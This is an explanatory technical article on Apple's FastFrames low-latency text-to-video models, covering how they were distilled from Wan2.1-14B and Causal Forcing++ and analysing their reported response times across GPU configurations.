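# FastFrames-L: Apple's low-latency text-to-video model

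## What Apple released and how video generators work

FastFrames-L is a text-to-video model, a program that generates a video clip from a written description (the prompt). Apple published it in November 2026. It has 14 billion parameters, the learned numbers that determine a model's output. A smaller version, FastFrames-S, has 1.3 billion. Both generate video at 480p, or 480 pixels high, which is less than half the height of full high-definition video. Apple built them to respond quickly, for uses where a person controls the video as it plays, as in a computer game.

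Apple released the weights and code on 18 November, according to a Chinese press report, 网易's *苹果开源两大视频生成模型！单卡延迟36毫秒，技术秘籍还能给别家模型提速* (2026). It put the weights (the parameters, as files that others can download and run) on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and the code on GitHub. Apple's research site listed the work on 3 December, according to a Japanese news item, らぼまる's *FastFrames、動画拡散モデルの重みを公開 約8倍速に* (2026).

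The accompanying paper is titled *FastFrames: Video Generation at Interactive Latency*. Its preprint number is from November, although a later Chinese report, IT之家's *苹果推出 FastFrames 实验模型，让 AI 生成视频支持低延迟实时交互* (2026), placed publication in December. That report credits the paper to Apple researchers without naming them, and the authors' names remain unconfirmed. In the abstract, which らぼまる quotes, the researchers claim that FastFrames "achieves interactive latency without compromising quality". Latency here means the delay between an input and the first frame that reflects it. They add that FastFrames matches the quality of a state-of-the-art model that is nearly eight times slower. The claim is interesting because most ways of making a video generator faster also make its pictures worse.

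According to Apple's model card, *FastFrames-L*, both models are autoregressive and use two denoising steps, terms that the rest of this section explains. Apple also released a faster version of LingBot 1.3B, a model from a team at the Chinese company Ant Group. Apple's version runs 16 times faster than the official one and lets the user move the camera through the generated scene. The release includes tools for measuring latency, scoring output on VBench (an automatic benchmark of picture quality and match to the prompt) and repeating the training of both FastFrames models. The licence restricts the weights to non-commercial research, and the instructions assume a Linux machine with an Nvidia GPU, the type of processor on which most AI models run.

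FastFrames-L and FastFrames-S generate video from a written prompt. To show that the same acceleration works when a user is steering, Apple also applied it to two outside models that accept other kinds of control. LingBot takes camera movements. The other, which *RealWonder* introduced in March 2026, takes physical actions. It runs a physics simulator at 30 frames per second alongside the video generator and uses the simulated motion to guide the picture. When press reports describe somebody walking through a FastFrames world, they are describing a demonstration of the modified LingBot.

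Apple had already released a text-to-video model, STARFlow-V, and published its code, as it did for FastFrames. STARFlow-V, which The Decoder covered, had trouble with physics (in one sample, an octopus glides through the glass that holds it). Unlike STARFlow-V, FastFrames uses diffusion, and much of the difficulty in making it fast comes from that.

### From noise to picture

A diffusion model generates a picture or video by starting from random noise and removing it in repeated passes. To train one, engineers mix a known amount of noise into a real clip and adjust the network until it can estimate what they added. After a very large number of these examples, the network can take a noisy clip and a caption and estimate how to change the clip toward a clean one that fits both.

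To generate a video, the program gives the network pure noise and the user's prompt. The network runs, the program removes part of the noise, and the slightly cleaner result goes back into the network. Each pass is called a denoising step. *Four Steps Instead of Thirty-Two* (Maier, 2026) describes a large network running repeatedly, each time moving the sample a little closer to a video.

The arithmetic is short in flow matching, a common version of the method. Call the clean clip x and the noise ε, and let t be the noise level, from 0 (clean) to 1 (pure noise). A partly noisy clip is then

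x(t) = (1 − t)·x + t·ε

and the network learns to estimate the direction v = ε − x. Generation begins at t = 1 and takes steps of length Δ against that direction:

x(t − Δ) = x(t) − Δ·v

If the estimate of v were exact, a single step of length 1 would produce a finished clip. The first estimate cannot be exact because pure noise does not indicate which clip to make. Thousands of clips would fit the prompt "a llama dancing on a stage", and the best estimate points toward their average, which is a blur. A small step in that direction sets a rough layout, which allows each later estimate to be sharper than the last.

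This is why ordinary diffusion models need many steps. The Nvidia models that Maier discusses use 32, and *From Slow Bidirectional to Fast Autoregressive Video Diffusion Models* (2024) set out to speed up a model that used 50. FastFrames uses two. Engineers reach such low numbers through distillation, which trains a faster student model to reproduce the output of a slower teacher. FastFrames-L started from Wan2.1-14B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Maier explains that a four-step student cannot follow every bend in the teacher's path from noise to video because it takes only a few large jumps, and a student with two steps can follow the path even less closely.

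Nearly all of this happens on compressed video. A 480p frame of 832 by 480 pixels takes about 1.2 million numbers to store, three colour values for each pixel, and running a network with billions of parameters on all of them would be very slow. So a separate network first learns to compress video into a smaller form, called the latent, and the generator works only on that. If the compression shrinks height and width eightfold, merges four successive frames into one latent frame and keeps 16 numbers at each position, four frames shrink from about 4.8 million numbers to about 100,000, a factor of 48.

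A network called the decoder turns the latents back into pixels so that people can watch the video. gen-ai.news' *Kyutai CADRE* (2026), an account of compression networks from the French laboratory Kyutai, points out that slow encoding and decoding make the whole system lag, however quick the generator is. The decoder's share of the delay also grows as the generator improves. If, to use invented figures, each denoising step took 10 milliseconds and decoding took 20, a 50-step generator would need 520 milliseconds in total, about 4% of it for decoding. With two steps, the total would fall to 40 milliseconds, and decoding would take half of it. A team that has already cut the steps to two therefore has to work on the decoder next, and Apple did train a new one.

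### Whole clips and successive frames

The number of steps determines how much computation a clip takes. The order in which frames appear also matters to a user who wants to steer the video as it is generated.

Most video diffusion models of the past few years have been bidirectional, meaning they generate all frames of a clip together, with each frame depending on earlier and later ones. A mechanism called attention lets every part of every frame draw on information from every other part. This improves the picture because, if a character leaves through a door at the end of the clip, the door can be in the right place from the beginning. But all the frames lose their noise at the same rate, so no frame is ready before the others. Nothing can appear on screen until the full sequence is complete, according to *Towards Instant Video Generation* (2026), a gen-ai.news report on research at the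 video company Runway.

If a user watching a generated corridor presses a key to turn the camera left, a bidirectional model that makes five-second clips has to finish the current clip first. The turn can begin only in the next clip, which the user also has to wait for. MIT's *Hybrid AI model crafts smooth, high-quality videos in seconds* says that whole-clip generation often gives photorealistic results, but is slow and leaves no room for changes on the fly.

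An autoregressive model, also called a causal model, generates frames in order, each depending only on earlier ones. When the user presses the key, the frames already on screen stay as they are, and the command becomes part of the input for the next frames. If the model is fast enough, the corridor starts to swing to the right almost at once. FastFrames and its relatives combine the two techniques, generating frames in order and using diffusion to produce the picture inside each one. *Causal Forcing* (2026) credits this combination with making game simulation and other interactive uses possible. An older alternative builds video incrementally from discrete symbols, much as a language model builds text, but it generally gives poorer pictures, according to *Causal Self Forcing* (2026).

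*From Slow Bidirectional to Fast Autoregressive Video Diffusion Models* compared bidirectional and autoregressive generation in 2024. Its bidirectional model took 219 seconds to generate a 128-frame clip, and a viewer saw nothing until the end. Its autoregressive model, CausVid, showed the first frame after 1.3 seconds and then produced about 9.4 frames per second, so the same clip would take roughly 15 seconds. Autoregressive generation allows the first frame to appear before the last one exists, but much of the drop in total time came from CausVid needing only four denoising steps where its teacher needed 50.

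Generating frames in order lowers quality. An autoregressive model builds each frame on its own earlier output, so small flaws can carry into the next frame and accumulate. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LongLive*, note that such models often get worse over long videos. In February 2026, *Causal Forcing* also found that when researchers distilled the same bidirectional teacher into autoregressive and bidirectional students, the best autoregressive ones still lagged well behind. Apple's claim to have lost no quality therefore needs a clear comparison model, since matching another fast autoregressive model is easier than matching a slow bidirectional one.

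Many systems compromise by generating a handful of frames together in a chunk, with attention running in both directions inside it, before starting the next. This helps quality and efficiency, but a key press can't affect the video until a new chunk starts. *Causal Forcing++* (2026) replaced chunks with single frames and cut the denoising steps from four to two. The delay before the first frame fell by half, and benchmark scores rose slightly. FastFrames-S uses this model, developed by other researchers, as its base and inherited the two denoising steps from it.

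Apple's model reduces the delay further, but interactive video generators already existed. *Autoregressive Adversarial Post-Training for Real-Time Interactive Video Generation* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that produces each latent frame in a single pass, streams it to the user and takes the user's reaction into account when producing the next. By November 2026, *Causal Self Forcing* listed about ten camera-controllable world models that grew out of autoregressive video diffusion, along with several systems for live talking avatars.

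### What the model keeps from past frames

An autoregressive model has to use the frames it has already made to keep the scene consistent. Otherwise, details such as the wallpaper in a corridor would change every time the camera moved. If the network processed all the earlier frames again for each new one, generation would get slower with every frame. The key-value cache avoids this repetition.

For each small patch of each frame, attention computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. The query of a patch in the new frame describes the information that patch needs. The network compares this query with the keys of patches in earlier frames, then adds up those patches' values, giving more weight to closer matches. When a patch of wall comes back into view, the network can therefore recover its colour and texture from a frame several seconds old.

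In an autoregressive model, past frames never depend on later ones, so their keys and values stay the same once the frames exist. The program can store them in a key-value cache and reuse them. With 100 past frames, the network computes keys and values only for the new frame instead of for all 101. A bidirectional model cannot do this within a clip, because every frame keeps changing as long as any other frame does. Yang and colleagues say this caching is a main reason causal models run faster.

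The cache takes up memory, grows with the length of the video unless the program discards old entries, and requires the GPU to spend time moving its contents. Runway measured this time in the system behind Runway Characters, a product that turns a still picture into a character users can talk with live. 凤凰网's *Runway实时视频生成论文* (2026) reports that the GPUs were spending about 29% of their time reprocessing data already in the cache and only about 6% on the attention computation that the cache supports. A redesign cut the time spent maintaining the cache from 69.7 to 6.2 milliseconds per generation step. Without that saving, a system that has to respond within a few dozen milliseconds would not work. Apple also trained a separate network to handle past frames, alongside the one that produces the visible picture.

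### Latency and throughput

People often judge real-time video models by throughput, the number of frames a system produces per second. That is enough for a viewer who only watches, because a film plays smoothly at 24 frames per second even if it starts a minute late. For a user who is steering the video, latency matters just as much, and a system can have both high throughput and long latency.

Suppose three models each produce 24 frames per second. The first makes frames one at a time, the second in groups of four and the third in groups of 24. Each reads keyboard input only when it starts a new group and shows nothing from a group until the whole group is ready.

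| Frames per group | Delay if the key press comes just before a new group starts | Delay if it comes just after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 42 milliseconds | 83 milliseconds |
| 4 | 167 milliseconds | 333 milliseconds |
| 24 | 1 second | 2 seconds |

All three play equally smoothly, but with the third, a player who wants to turn left at a junction will often have passed it before the camera turns.

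Real systems show the same gap between frame rate and latency. *ABot-World-0* (2026) describes a world model that streams video at up to 16 frames per second on a single desktop GPU but takes 1.2 seconds, or about 19 frames, to show the first frame that reflects an action. Kyutai's system runs at 20 frames per second with a latency just under 230 milliseconds, or between four and five frames. Runway Characters runs at 24 frames per second in groups of four, so each group has to be ready within 166.7 milliseconds. The three systems use different hardware and picture sizes, so these figures can't be used to rank them, but in each case the frame rate alone would give a poor idea of how the system feels to use.

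A faster response can also mean a lower frame rate. *ABot-World-0* notes that generating one frame at a time gives the fastest response, because each new command can affect the next frame, but that it limits the frame rate, because every frame then needs its own full round of denoising. Going from four denoising steps to two shortens each round, which helps both response time and frame rate.

Adding GPUs increases throughput more easily than it reduces latency. Eight GPUs that each serve a different user produce eight times as many frames as one, but each user waits just as long. To shorten the wait, engineers have to split the work on a single frame among several GPUs, which adds time for exchanging intermediate results. Runway used four GPUs this way for one conversation, and part of its speed-up came from exchanging data while the computation was still running. A latency figure for FastFrames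 therefore means little without the number of GPUs used.

Apple's paper names games, world simulation and predictive models for robots as uses for this kind of video model. People playing a game or exploring a simulated world in real time, such as Google DeepMind's *Genie 4*, steer by what they see, so if the picture lags, they turn too far. A robot that uses a video model to predict the result of a movement needs the prediction before it has to move. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Action* (2026), which presents a model for robot control, cites latency as a practical limit on using today's strongest reasoning systems for such work.

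## How FastFrames-L was trained from Alibaba's Wan2.1-14B

FastFrames-L began as Wan2.1-14B, Alibaba's bidirectional text-to-video model. Apple distilled it into a model that generates frames in order with two denoising steps. Apple then trained two more networks to run alongside that model, one to output the visible frames and the other to process past frames. For FastFrames-S, Apple started with a 1.3-billion-parameter Wan model that other researchers had already distilled, left it unchanged, and trained only the two extra networks.

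Exactly how Apple distilled the 14-billion-parameter model is unconfirmed. However, the methods it could have used are public, and FastFrames-S contains the unmodified product of one of them.

### CausVid and distribution matching

This line of work starts with CausVid, a four-step model that researchers at MIT and Adobe distilled from a 50-step bidirectional teacher and published in December 2024.

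The researchers copied the teacher's weights into the student and restricted the student's attention so that each frame could attend only to its own chunk and earlier ones. The student therefore started with what the teacher had learned about images and motion, but it still needed retraining because the copied weights had been trained with access to later frames.

CausVid kept the bidirectional teacher instead of taking the obvious next step, which was to train a slow causal model first and use that as the teacher. *From Slow Bidirectional to Fast Autoregressive Video Diffusion Models* argues that causal models accumulate errors and that a weak teacher makes a weak student. The researchers had the student copy the bidirectional teacher's paths from noise to video only as preparation. For the main training they used distribution matching distillation (DMD), a method from image generation that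 allows the teacher and the student to have different architectures. DMD requires only that the student's clips as a whole be statistically similar to the teacher's, not that both models produce the same clip from the same noise.

Training changes the student's weights a little at a time, against this gradient:

∇L = E[(s_fake − s_real) · ∂G/∂θ]

G is the student, θ stands for its weights, and ∂G/∂θ describes how its clip would change if the weights changed slightly. L is the mismatch between the student's clips and the teacher's. E means an average over many prompts, samples of random noise and noise levels. (The full formula also has a weight for each noise level, which does not affect the argument.)

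The two s terms are scores. A score is the direction in which a small change to a noisy clip would raise its probability fastest. Any diffusion model can supply one. In the notation of flow matching, the network's estimate v implies an estimate of the noise, ε = x(t) + (1 − t)·v, and the score is −ε/t, which points away from the noise.

For each student update, the training program adds noise to a clip from the student and passes it to two diffusion models. The frozen teacher supplies s_real, and the critic supplies s_fake. The critic starts as a copy of a pretrained diffusion model and keeps training on the student's latest clips, so its score reflects what the student currently tends to produce. Training alternates between updating the student and updating the critic. Because training moves against the gradient, each student update pushes the student's clip along s_real − s_fake, toward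 clips that are probable under the teacher and away from those common in the student's output.

A toy example shows why both scores are necessary. Suppose each clip is a single number, its brightness, and the teacher's clips have a mean of 5 while the student's have a mean of 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. The score of a bell curve at x is (mean − x)/variance, so s_real is 5 − x, s_fake is 3 − x, and s_fake − s_real is −2 everywhere. If θ simply shifts the brightness of every clip, the gradient is −2 and training raises θ. Once the student's mean reaches 5, the scores cancel and the updates stop.

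The student's mean may instead be right while its clips are too alike, with a standard deviation of 0.5. For a clip at 5.2, s_real is −0.2 and s_fake is −0.8. s_fake − s_real is therefore −0.6, so the update makes the clip even brighter and moves it further from the mean. The critic restores variety this way, whereas with s_real alone, every clip would move toward the single most probable one.

DMD can still lose variety in a coarser way. It reduces the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log p_student − log p_teacher over the student's own clips. This divergence rises sharply when the student makes clips that the teacher would almost never make, but only a little when the student leaves out whole kinds of clip that the teacher would sometimes make. The student therefore tends to concentrate on the most probable results, which gives sharp pictures but causes trouble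 when each frame depends on the last.

### Training a student on its own frames

CausVid trained its student to remove noise added to each chunk of a real clip, using the real earlier chunks as context. When the student generates a video, it instead continues from frames it has just made, which contain kinds of small flaws that never appeared in its training context. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias.

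The flaws compound. If each new latent frame came out 2% brighter than the one before, the last of the 21 latent frames in an 81-frame Wan2.1 clip would be about 49% brighter than the first. If the model generated chunks of three latent frames and made the same error once per chunk, the last would be only 13% brighter. Frame-by-frame generation responds faster to a user, but errors can build up over more steps.

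Self Forcing, a method from 2025, closes the gap by training the student on clips it generates itself. It produces each whole clip exactly as it would in use, continuing each chunk from its own earlier output through the key-value cache. The teacher and critic then score the finished clip. If the picture has grown too bright by the end, the whole clip has a low probability under the teacher, and the update changes the weights that caused the drift. The student also learns to produce acceptable frames after a flawed one, which it never had to do when training on real footage.

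This training is practical because the student generates video in few steps. Generating seven chunks for a single training example takes 28 passes of the network with a four-step model, compared with 350 with a 50-step model. But the student must be able to generate recognisable video in a few steps before this training begins, because DMD improves the clips it receives and cannot do much with blurry ones.

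### How Causal Forcing++ prepares the student

CausVid and Self Forcing prepared the student by running the bidirectional teacher from noise to finished clip, saving the intermediate stages, and training the student to produce the finished clip from any of those stages in one step. *Causal Forcing* showed in February 2026 why this fails for an autoregressive student.

Suppose two clips show a woman walking toward a fork in a path. The noisy tenth frame is the same in both, but the noise in the later frames leads to a left turn in one clip and a right turn in the other. The bidirectional teacher uses those later frames, so it denoises the tenth frame with her head turned left in the first clip and right in the second. The student has only the noisy tenth frame and the frames before it, so it gets two different targets for the same input. The answer with the smallest average error is midway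 between them, a smeared face. The researchers proved that such conflicting targets are not rare. They also tested whether DMD could fix the problem afterwards, by starting an autoregressive student from a bidirectional model that could already generate in a few steps. The results were still much worse than those of a bidirectional student.

The researchers solved this by making the teacher causal for this preparatory stage, so that each noisy frame, given the frames before it, leads to one finished frame. This worked but took a lot of computation and storage, because the causal teacher had to run 48 denoising steps for each of about 80,000 training clips and the researchers had to store all the paths.

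*Causal Forcing++*, from largely the same group at Tsinghua University and the company ShengShu, removed most of that cost in May 2026. Its training has three stages:

1. The researchers retrain Wan2.1-1.3B, the small sibling of Apple's base model, as a causal model that still needs many steps. It learns to denoise each frame given clean, real earlier frames. This takes 20,000 training steps.
2. They distil this causal model into a student that works in a few steps, using consistency distillation, for 5,000 training steps.
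3. They apply DMD to clips that the student generates from its own frames, as in Self Forcing, for 1,000 training steps.

Consistency distillation, the new part, relies on the fact that every point on one denoising path leads to the same finished frame. In flow matching, the student's estimate of that frame is

G(x(t), t) = x(t) − t·v

which at t = 0 is just the input. The training program takes a real frame, adds noise up to level t and has the causal teacher perform a single small denoising step, down to t − Δ. The student estimates the finished frame from both points, and training pulls the first estimate toward the second:

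G(x(t), t) → G(x(t − Δ), t − Δ)

The second estimate comes from a slowly updated average of the student's past weights, which keeps the target steady. Near t = 0 there is so little noise that the estimate has to be almost right. The student learns to match that estimate at the next noise level up, and repeats this through 48 levels in all, until a single step from pure noise ends close to where the teacher's full path would have ended.

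The student learns the same thing as before, but the teacher performs one step per training example instead of 48, and no paths need to be stored. At the same scale of 80,000 clips, the compute for this second stage fell from about 11,600 GPU-hours to 2,900 on Nvidia's A800, or from seven and a half days to just under two on 64 GPUs. The extra storage fell from about 1,900 GiB to zero. The fourfold reduction in GPU-hours applies only to this stage, not to the whole pipeline.

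The researchers then compared five ways of preparing a student for the final stage. The table gives their results for students that generate frame by frame in two steps, the setting that FastFrames-S inherited. Dynamic degree measures how much motion the videos contain.

| Preparation of the student | VBench total | Dynamic degree | Preparation cost (A800 GPU-hours) | Extra storage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
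| Paths from a bidirectional teacher, as in Self Forcing | 79.44 | 0 | 5,000 | 1,500 GiB |
| Causal model with no few-step training | 82.43 | 8 | none | none |
| Paths from a causal teacher, as in Causal Forcing | 83.77 | 57 | 11,600 | 1,900 GiB |
| DMD with a causal teacher | 83.73 | 69 | 2,900 | none |
| Consistency distillation, as in Causal Forcing++ | 84.14 | 64 | 2,900 | none |

The methods in the first two rows fail because their videos barely move. Consistency distillation beats the older path method by a much smaller margin, 0.37 points, and the researchers had prepared the path version for four steps, which puts it at some disadvantage here. The saving in compute is the stronger reason to prefer the new method.

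DMD with a causal teacher takes the same amount of compute and produces more movement, but it was a worse starting point overall. Its first few frames were sharper than those from consistency distillation, but the video then drifted quickly. The researchers attribute this to DMD's tendency to concentrate on the most probable results. When earlier frames are slightly off, the narrow range of likely next frames shifts towards bad ones, while a broader range would still include some good ones. This is an intuition they did not prove, but it fits the good early frames and poor later ones.

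In the finished two-step model, the first step starts from pure noise and the second from a noise level of about 0.83, which it has to remove all at once. The model uses four steps for the opening latent frame, because it has no earlier frames to build on and every later frame depends on it, and two steps for each of the 20 frames that follow.

### A teacher with access to later frames

The final stage of Causal Forcing++ still uses a bidirectional teacher, Wan2.1-14B, which supplies s_real and is larger than the teacher used in the rest of the pipeline. Both FastFrames models therefore depend on this Alibaba model. FastFrames-L is derived from it directly, and the other model's generator was trained with its scores.

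A bidirectional teacher scores each frame of a finished clip using all the others, including later ones. Suppose a dog trots toward a gate and jumps over it ten frames later. The teacher may score the earlier frame as more probable if the dog is already crouching. But the student generated that frame before the jump existed, so the resulting update corrects the student based on information it didn't have.

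In August 2026, Bandyopadhyay, Ren and colleagues proposed a remedy in *Context-Matched Distillation*. They retrain the bidirectional model as a causal one and use it as the teacher, so that it scores each frame based only on earlier frames and the controls the user has already given. The student starts from the same weights, so it does not need the separate preparatory stage used in Causal Forcing++.

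They tested the idea on a 2-billion-parameter Nvidia model that continues a video from a still image. Replacing the bidirectional teacher with a causal one raised the total VBench score from 82.65 to 88.33. The bidirectional version had more movement but much lower picture quality. The change mattered even more with camera control, because a bidirectional teacher also has access to camera commands that the user has not yet given. The average error in camera rotation fell from 5.7 degrees to 1.7 on the easier of two test sets, and from 7.1 to 2.2 on the harder one.

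Their finished method also scored 88.46, compared with 87.35 for Causal Forcing++. This is weaker evidence than the test in which only the teacher changed, because the two models have different base networks and the researchers had to adapt Causal Forcing++ from text prompts to starting images.

Using a causal teacher again raises the concern that the student may inherit the teacher's drift, which is why CausVid avoided one. *Causal Self Forcing*, from November 2026, argues that a teacher in DMD has no drift of its own to pass on, because it only scores the student's clips and never generates video. But its scores depend on the earlier frames it receives as context. If it receives the student's earlier frames without added noise, it scores the next frame as a continuation of a flawed video. Adding heavy noise to those frames first hides most of their flaws.

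The researchers tested this with one causal teacher, which got 69.6 on WBench, a benchmark for world models, when it generated video by itself. One student, which the teacher scored against clean earlier frames, reached 68.2, while another, scored against heavily noised frames, reached 75.7, well above the teacher. A student of a bidirectional teacher reached 72.8, and one trained with Context-Matched Distillation, which adds only light noise, reached 72.3.

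So the big advantage that Bandyopadhyay's team measured over a bidirectional teacher disappeared in another team's test, though the base models and benchmarks differed and each team was testing its own method against a rival's. Both teams still got their best student from a causal teacher that scored against noisy context, but they disagree about how much noise to use. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues found that, in their setting, clean earlier frames lowered the score from 88.33 to 87.25, moderate noise raised it to 88.46, and more noise lowered it again to 88.06.

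### Apple's recipes

For FastFrames-S, Apple froze the Causal Forcing++ generator, according to 网易, and trained the two extra networks around it. Freezing the generator means less training and keeps its weights from getting worse, so any loss of picture quality has to come from the new networks or from the way Apple runs the generator. The generator still performs two full denoising passes for each latent frame after the first.

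The frame output network replaces Wan's decoder. It is less obvious what the history network replaces, but the way these models fill their key-value cache suggests an answer.

The input to the second denoising pass is still a noisy frame, so the keys and values from that pass describe a noisy frame. The next frame needs keys and values from a clean one. The standard solution is to run the whole generator once more on the finished frame, just to fill the cache. *Causal Self Forcing* describes such a pass after its four denoising steps. The extra pass would be negligible with 50 steps, but with two it is a third of the generator's work.

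The published speeds of Causal Forcing++ fit this count. On a single A800, excluding decoding time, it produced 20.7 frames per second with one denoising step and 14.1 with two. That drop of about a third is what a change from two passes per frame to three would cause. If the generator did nothing but denoising, doubling the steps should have roughly halved the speed.

Apple's history network is probably a smaller network that produces the cache entries directly, which would remove the extra pass. Removing one pass in three could make the generator at most 1.5 times as fast, so much of the 7.6-fold speed-up that Apple reports for FastFrames-S must come from the new decoder and from running the remaining passes faster.

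Both networks would have ready-made training targets because, for any latent, the original decoder already produces the right pixels and the generator's extra pass produces the right cache entries. Apple's loss functions, the sizes of the two networks, the training data and the computing time remain unconfirmed. Any ablations, meaning tests that remove one component at a time, are also unconfirmed, so it is impossible to tell how much each network contributes.

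The history network is more likely than the decoder to cause drift in long videos. A poor cache entry can introduce errors into every later frame that uses it, and a frozen generator cannot learn to compensate. Decoder errors affect only the visible picture, because the generator works on latents, not pixels. Training the history network on the generator's own continuing output, similar to Self Forcing, would be the natural precaution.

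FastFrames-L needed an extra training stage because Causal Forcing++ exists only for the 1.3-billion-parameter model. Apple first distilled Wan2.1-14B to generate successive frames in fewer steps, then trained the two companion networks. Apple's model card gives separate training instructions for each model, starting from Causal Forcing++ for FastFrames-S and from Wan2.1-14B for FastFrames-L.

Krea, a company that makes AI image and video tools, had already distilled a model of this size into an autoregressive one. It used Self Forcing to produce Krea Realtime 14B, which also derives from Wan2.1-14B and which Apple chose as its comparison model. Krea described it as more than ten times larger than existing real-time video models, and had to develop memory optimisations to train it, because DMD uses a teacher, a critic and a student at the same time. If all three have 14 billion parameters,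 their weights alone take up 84 GB at two bytes per parameter, before counting the much larger amount of working data that training requires. Krea also changed how it handled the key-value cache in two ways to limit the accumulation of errors, so training on the student's own frames had not completely solved that problem at this scale.

The teacher's access to later frames is certainly a problem for FastFrames-S and possibly for FastFrames-L. FastFrames-S contains a generator whose final training stage used a bidirectional teacher. Its weights were then frozen, so any effects of that teacher's scores remain. If the original bidirectional Wan2.1-14B supplied the scores for FastFrames-L, as the original bidirectional model did in CausVid and Self Forcing, the large model has the same weakness. Apple could have avoided it by first retraining Wan as a causal teacher. *Context-Matched Distillation*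 had appeared three months before the release, but whether Apple did anything similar is unconfirmed.

The harm is probably smaller for plain text-to-video generation than for a steered camera, because the prompt stays the same and there are no future commands to leak into the scores. Information from later frames can still leak, though, and the improvement from 82.65 to 88.33 came from videos without camera control. Apple's comparisons would not reveal the problem, because Causal Forcing++ and Krea Realtime both learned from bidirectional teachers, so a FastFrames model could match either in quality and share the flaw.

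## How fast it responds: the timing measurements

Apple's researchers aimed for a response within 50 milliseconds of a user's input. They based the target on earlier human-computer interaction research, which, according to IT之家, found that people start to notice lag at about 50 to 60 milliseconds. Which study Apple relied on is unconfirmed, and this matters because the threshold depends on the task. People notice a much shorter delay when dragging an object under a fingertip than when pressing a button and waiting for a light. Turning a camera with a key is more like pressing the button, so 50 milliseconds is a sensible target for a keyboard-controlled world. It would be too lenient for a headset, where the picture has to follow the head.

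### Results on one GPU and on eight

Apple timed both models on Nvidia's B200, a data-centre GPU, using one and then eight.

| Model | B200 GPUs | Response time (milliseconds) | Compared with the target of 50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FastFrames-S | 1 | 36 | 14 under |
| FastFrames-S | 8 | 14 | 36 under |
| FastFrames-L | 1 | 158 | 108 over |
| FastFrames-L | 8 | 45 | 5 under |

On a single GPU, FastFrames-L takes more than three times as long to respond as Apple's target. ITBear's *苹果新AI视频模型FastFrames实现50毫秒级交互* (2026) says the researchers met or approached the target in most configurations. That is true by count, since three of the four results are under 50 milliseconds. But headlines about a 36-millisecond model refer to FastFrames-S, which has less than a tenth as many parameters as FastFrames-L. FastFrames-L needs several B200s to respond that quickly.

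With eight GPUs, FastFrames-L responds 158/45 = 3.5 times faster. Perfect scaling would make it eight times faster, so Apple got 44% of the ideal. FastFrames-S gains a factor of 2.6, or 32% of the ideal. A standard way to describe such results is to split the response time into a part s that stays the same however many GPUs share the work and a part p that they can divide evenly:

T(n) = s + p/n

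Two measurements are enough to solve for both parts. For FastFrames-L, s is about 29 milliseconds and p about 129. For FastFrames-S, they are about 11 and 25. By this estimate, FastFrames-L would take 61 milliseconds on four GPUs and would need seven to get under 50. It would never respond in less than 29 milliseconds, however many GPUs Apple added. The formula is crude because the time GPUs spend exchanging intermediate results usually grows with their number. It is also untested, because solving for s and p uses both of the measurements available for each model.

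Cutting latency by a factor of 3.5 with eight GPUs is respectable. *Block Cascading* (2025) roughly doubled the frame rate of similar models with five GPUs, reaching 30 frames per second with 1.3 billion parameters and 12.5 with 14 billion. It starts denoising the next blocks of frames before the current block is finished. This helps someone who is only watching, but when a player presses a key, the blocks already in progress were started under the old command.

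A rough calculation shows why one GPU is not enough for the large model. At 832 by 480 pixels, Wan's network processes each latent frame as 1,560 patches. Each patch requires about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so one pass of a 14-billion-parameter network takes around 44 trillion operations and two passes take 87 trillion. A B200 can perform at most about 2,250 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At that speed, the two denoising passes would take 39 milliseconds, but real programs often reach only half the peak speed. Attention to past frames and decoding take additional time. Using 8-bit numbers would double the peak speed, but whether Apple did so is unconfirmed.

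The same count for FastFrames-S gives less than 4 milliseconds. Most of its 36 milliseconds must therefore go to other work, such as attention to past frames, decoding and the fixed time needed to launch many operations that are too small to fill the GPU. This would explain why FastFrames-L takes only 4.4 times as long with almost 11 times as many parameters, and why FastFrames-S gains less from extra GPUs.

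### What the clock covers

When a player presses a key, the computer registers it and sends the command to the GPU. The program may be too busy to read the command straight away. The model then generates and decodes new frames, the server compresses them and sends them back, and the player's screen shows them at its next refresh. A response time could cover all of these steps or only the model's work.

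It is unconfirmed when Apple starts and stops timing, and whether the result includes network and display delay. The press descriptions suggest two different measurements. 网易 calls the 36 milliseconds a generation delay, which seems to cover only the model's processing time. For the modified LingBot, IT之家 gives the time between a key press and the camera moving, which seems to include more than the model's processing time.

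The difference is large enough to decide whether FastFrames meets the target. People notice the whole delay between acting and seeing the result, and a player using a data-centre GPU normally connects to it over a network. Suppose the network adds 20 milliseconds for the round trip and video compression adds 10, figures that are invented but not extreme. A screen that refreshes 60 times per second adds another 8 on average. If Apple timed only the model, a FastFrames-S user on one GPU would wait 74 milliseconds and a FastFrames-L user on eight GPUs would wait 83. Of Apple's four configurations, only FastFrames-S on eight GPUs would come close to the target, at 52. Running the model on the player's own device would remove the network delay, and Apple's researchers list this as a future goal.

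The wait before the program reads a command depends on how many frames the model makes at once. In the Causal Forcing++ generator inside FastFrames-S, the first latent frame becomes one visible frame and each later one becomes four, so FastFrames-S must work in steps of four visible frames. FastFrames-L comes from the same Wan family and very likely does the same, though this is unconfirmed.

If the reported times cover all the work on one latent frame, FastFrames-L would produce four frames every 158 milliseconds on one GPU, or about 25 per second, and 89 per second on eight. FastFrames-S would produce 111 per second on one GPU and 286 on eight. A single B200 would therefore be enough for FastFrames-L to play video smoothly at cinema speed, though its response time is three times the target.

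Even when a model generates frames faster than they play, a key press takes time to affect the picture. At 24 frames per second, four frames last 167 milliseconds. FastFrames-S generates the next four in 36 milliseconds, so the program can wait to read the keyboard until 36 milliseconds before the current group ends. A key press just before that moment affects the picture 36 milliseconds later, but one just after it has to wait for another whole group to play, for a total delay of 203 milliseconds.

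| Model and B200 GPUs | Shortest delay at 24 frames per second (milliseconds) | Average | Longest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FastFrames-S, 8 | 14 | 97 | 181 |
| FastFrames-S, 1 | 36 | 119 | 203 |
| FastFrames-L, 8 | 45 | 128 | 212 |
| FastFrames-L, 1 | 158 | 241 | 325 |

On this calculation, adding seven GPUs to FastFrames-L cuts the average delay by a little less than half, not by a factor of 3.5. A program could avoid the wait by dropping the rest of a group when the player presses a key. But the model has already stored the whole group as part of the past, so the picture would jump by up to three frames. How Apple's demonstration handles this is unconfirmed. If it shows every frame at normal speed, the 52 milliseconds reported for LingBot is closer to the best-case delay than to the average.

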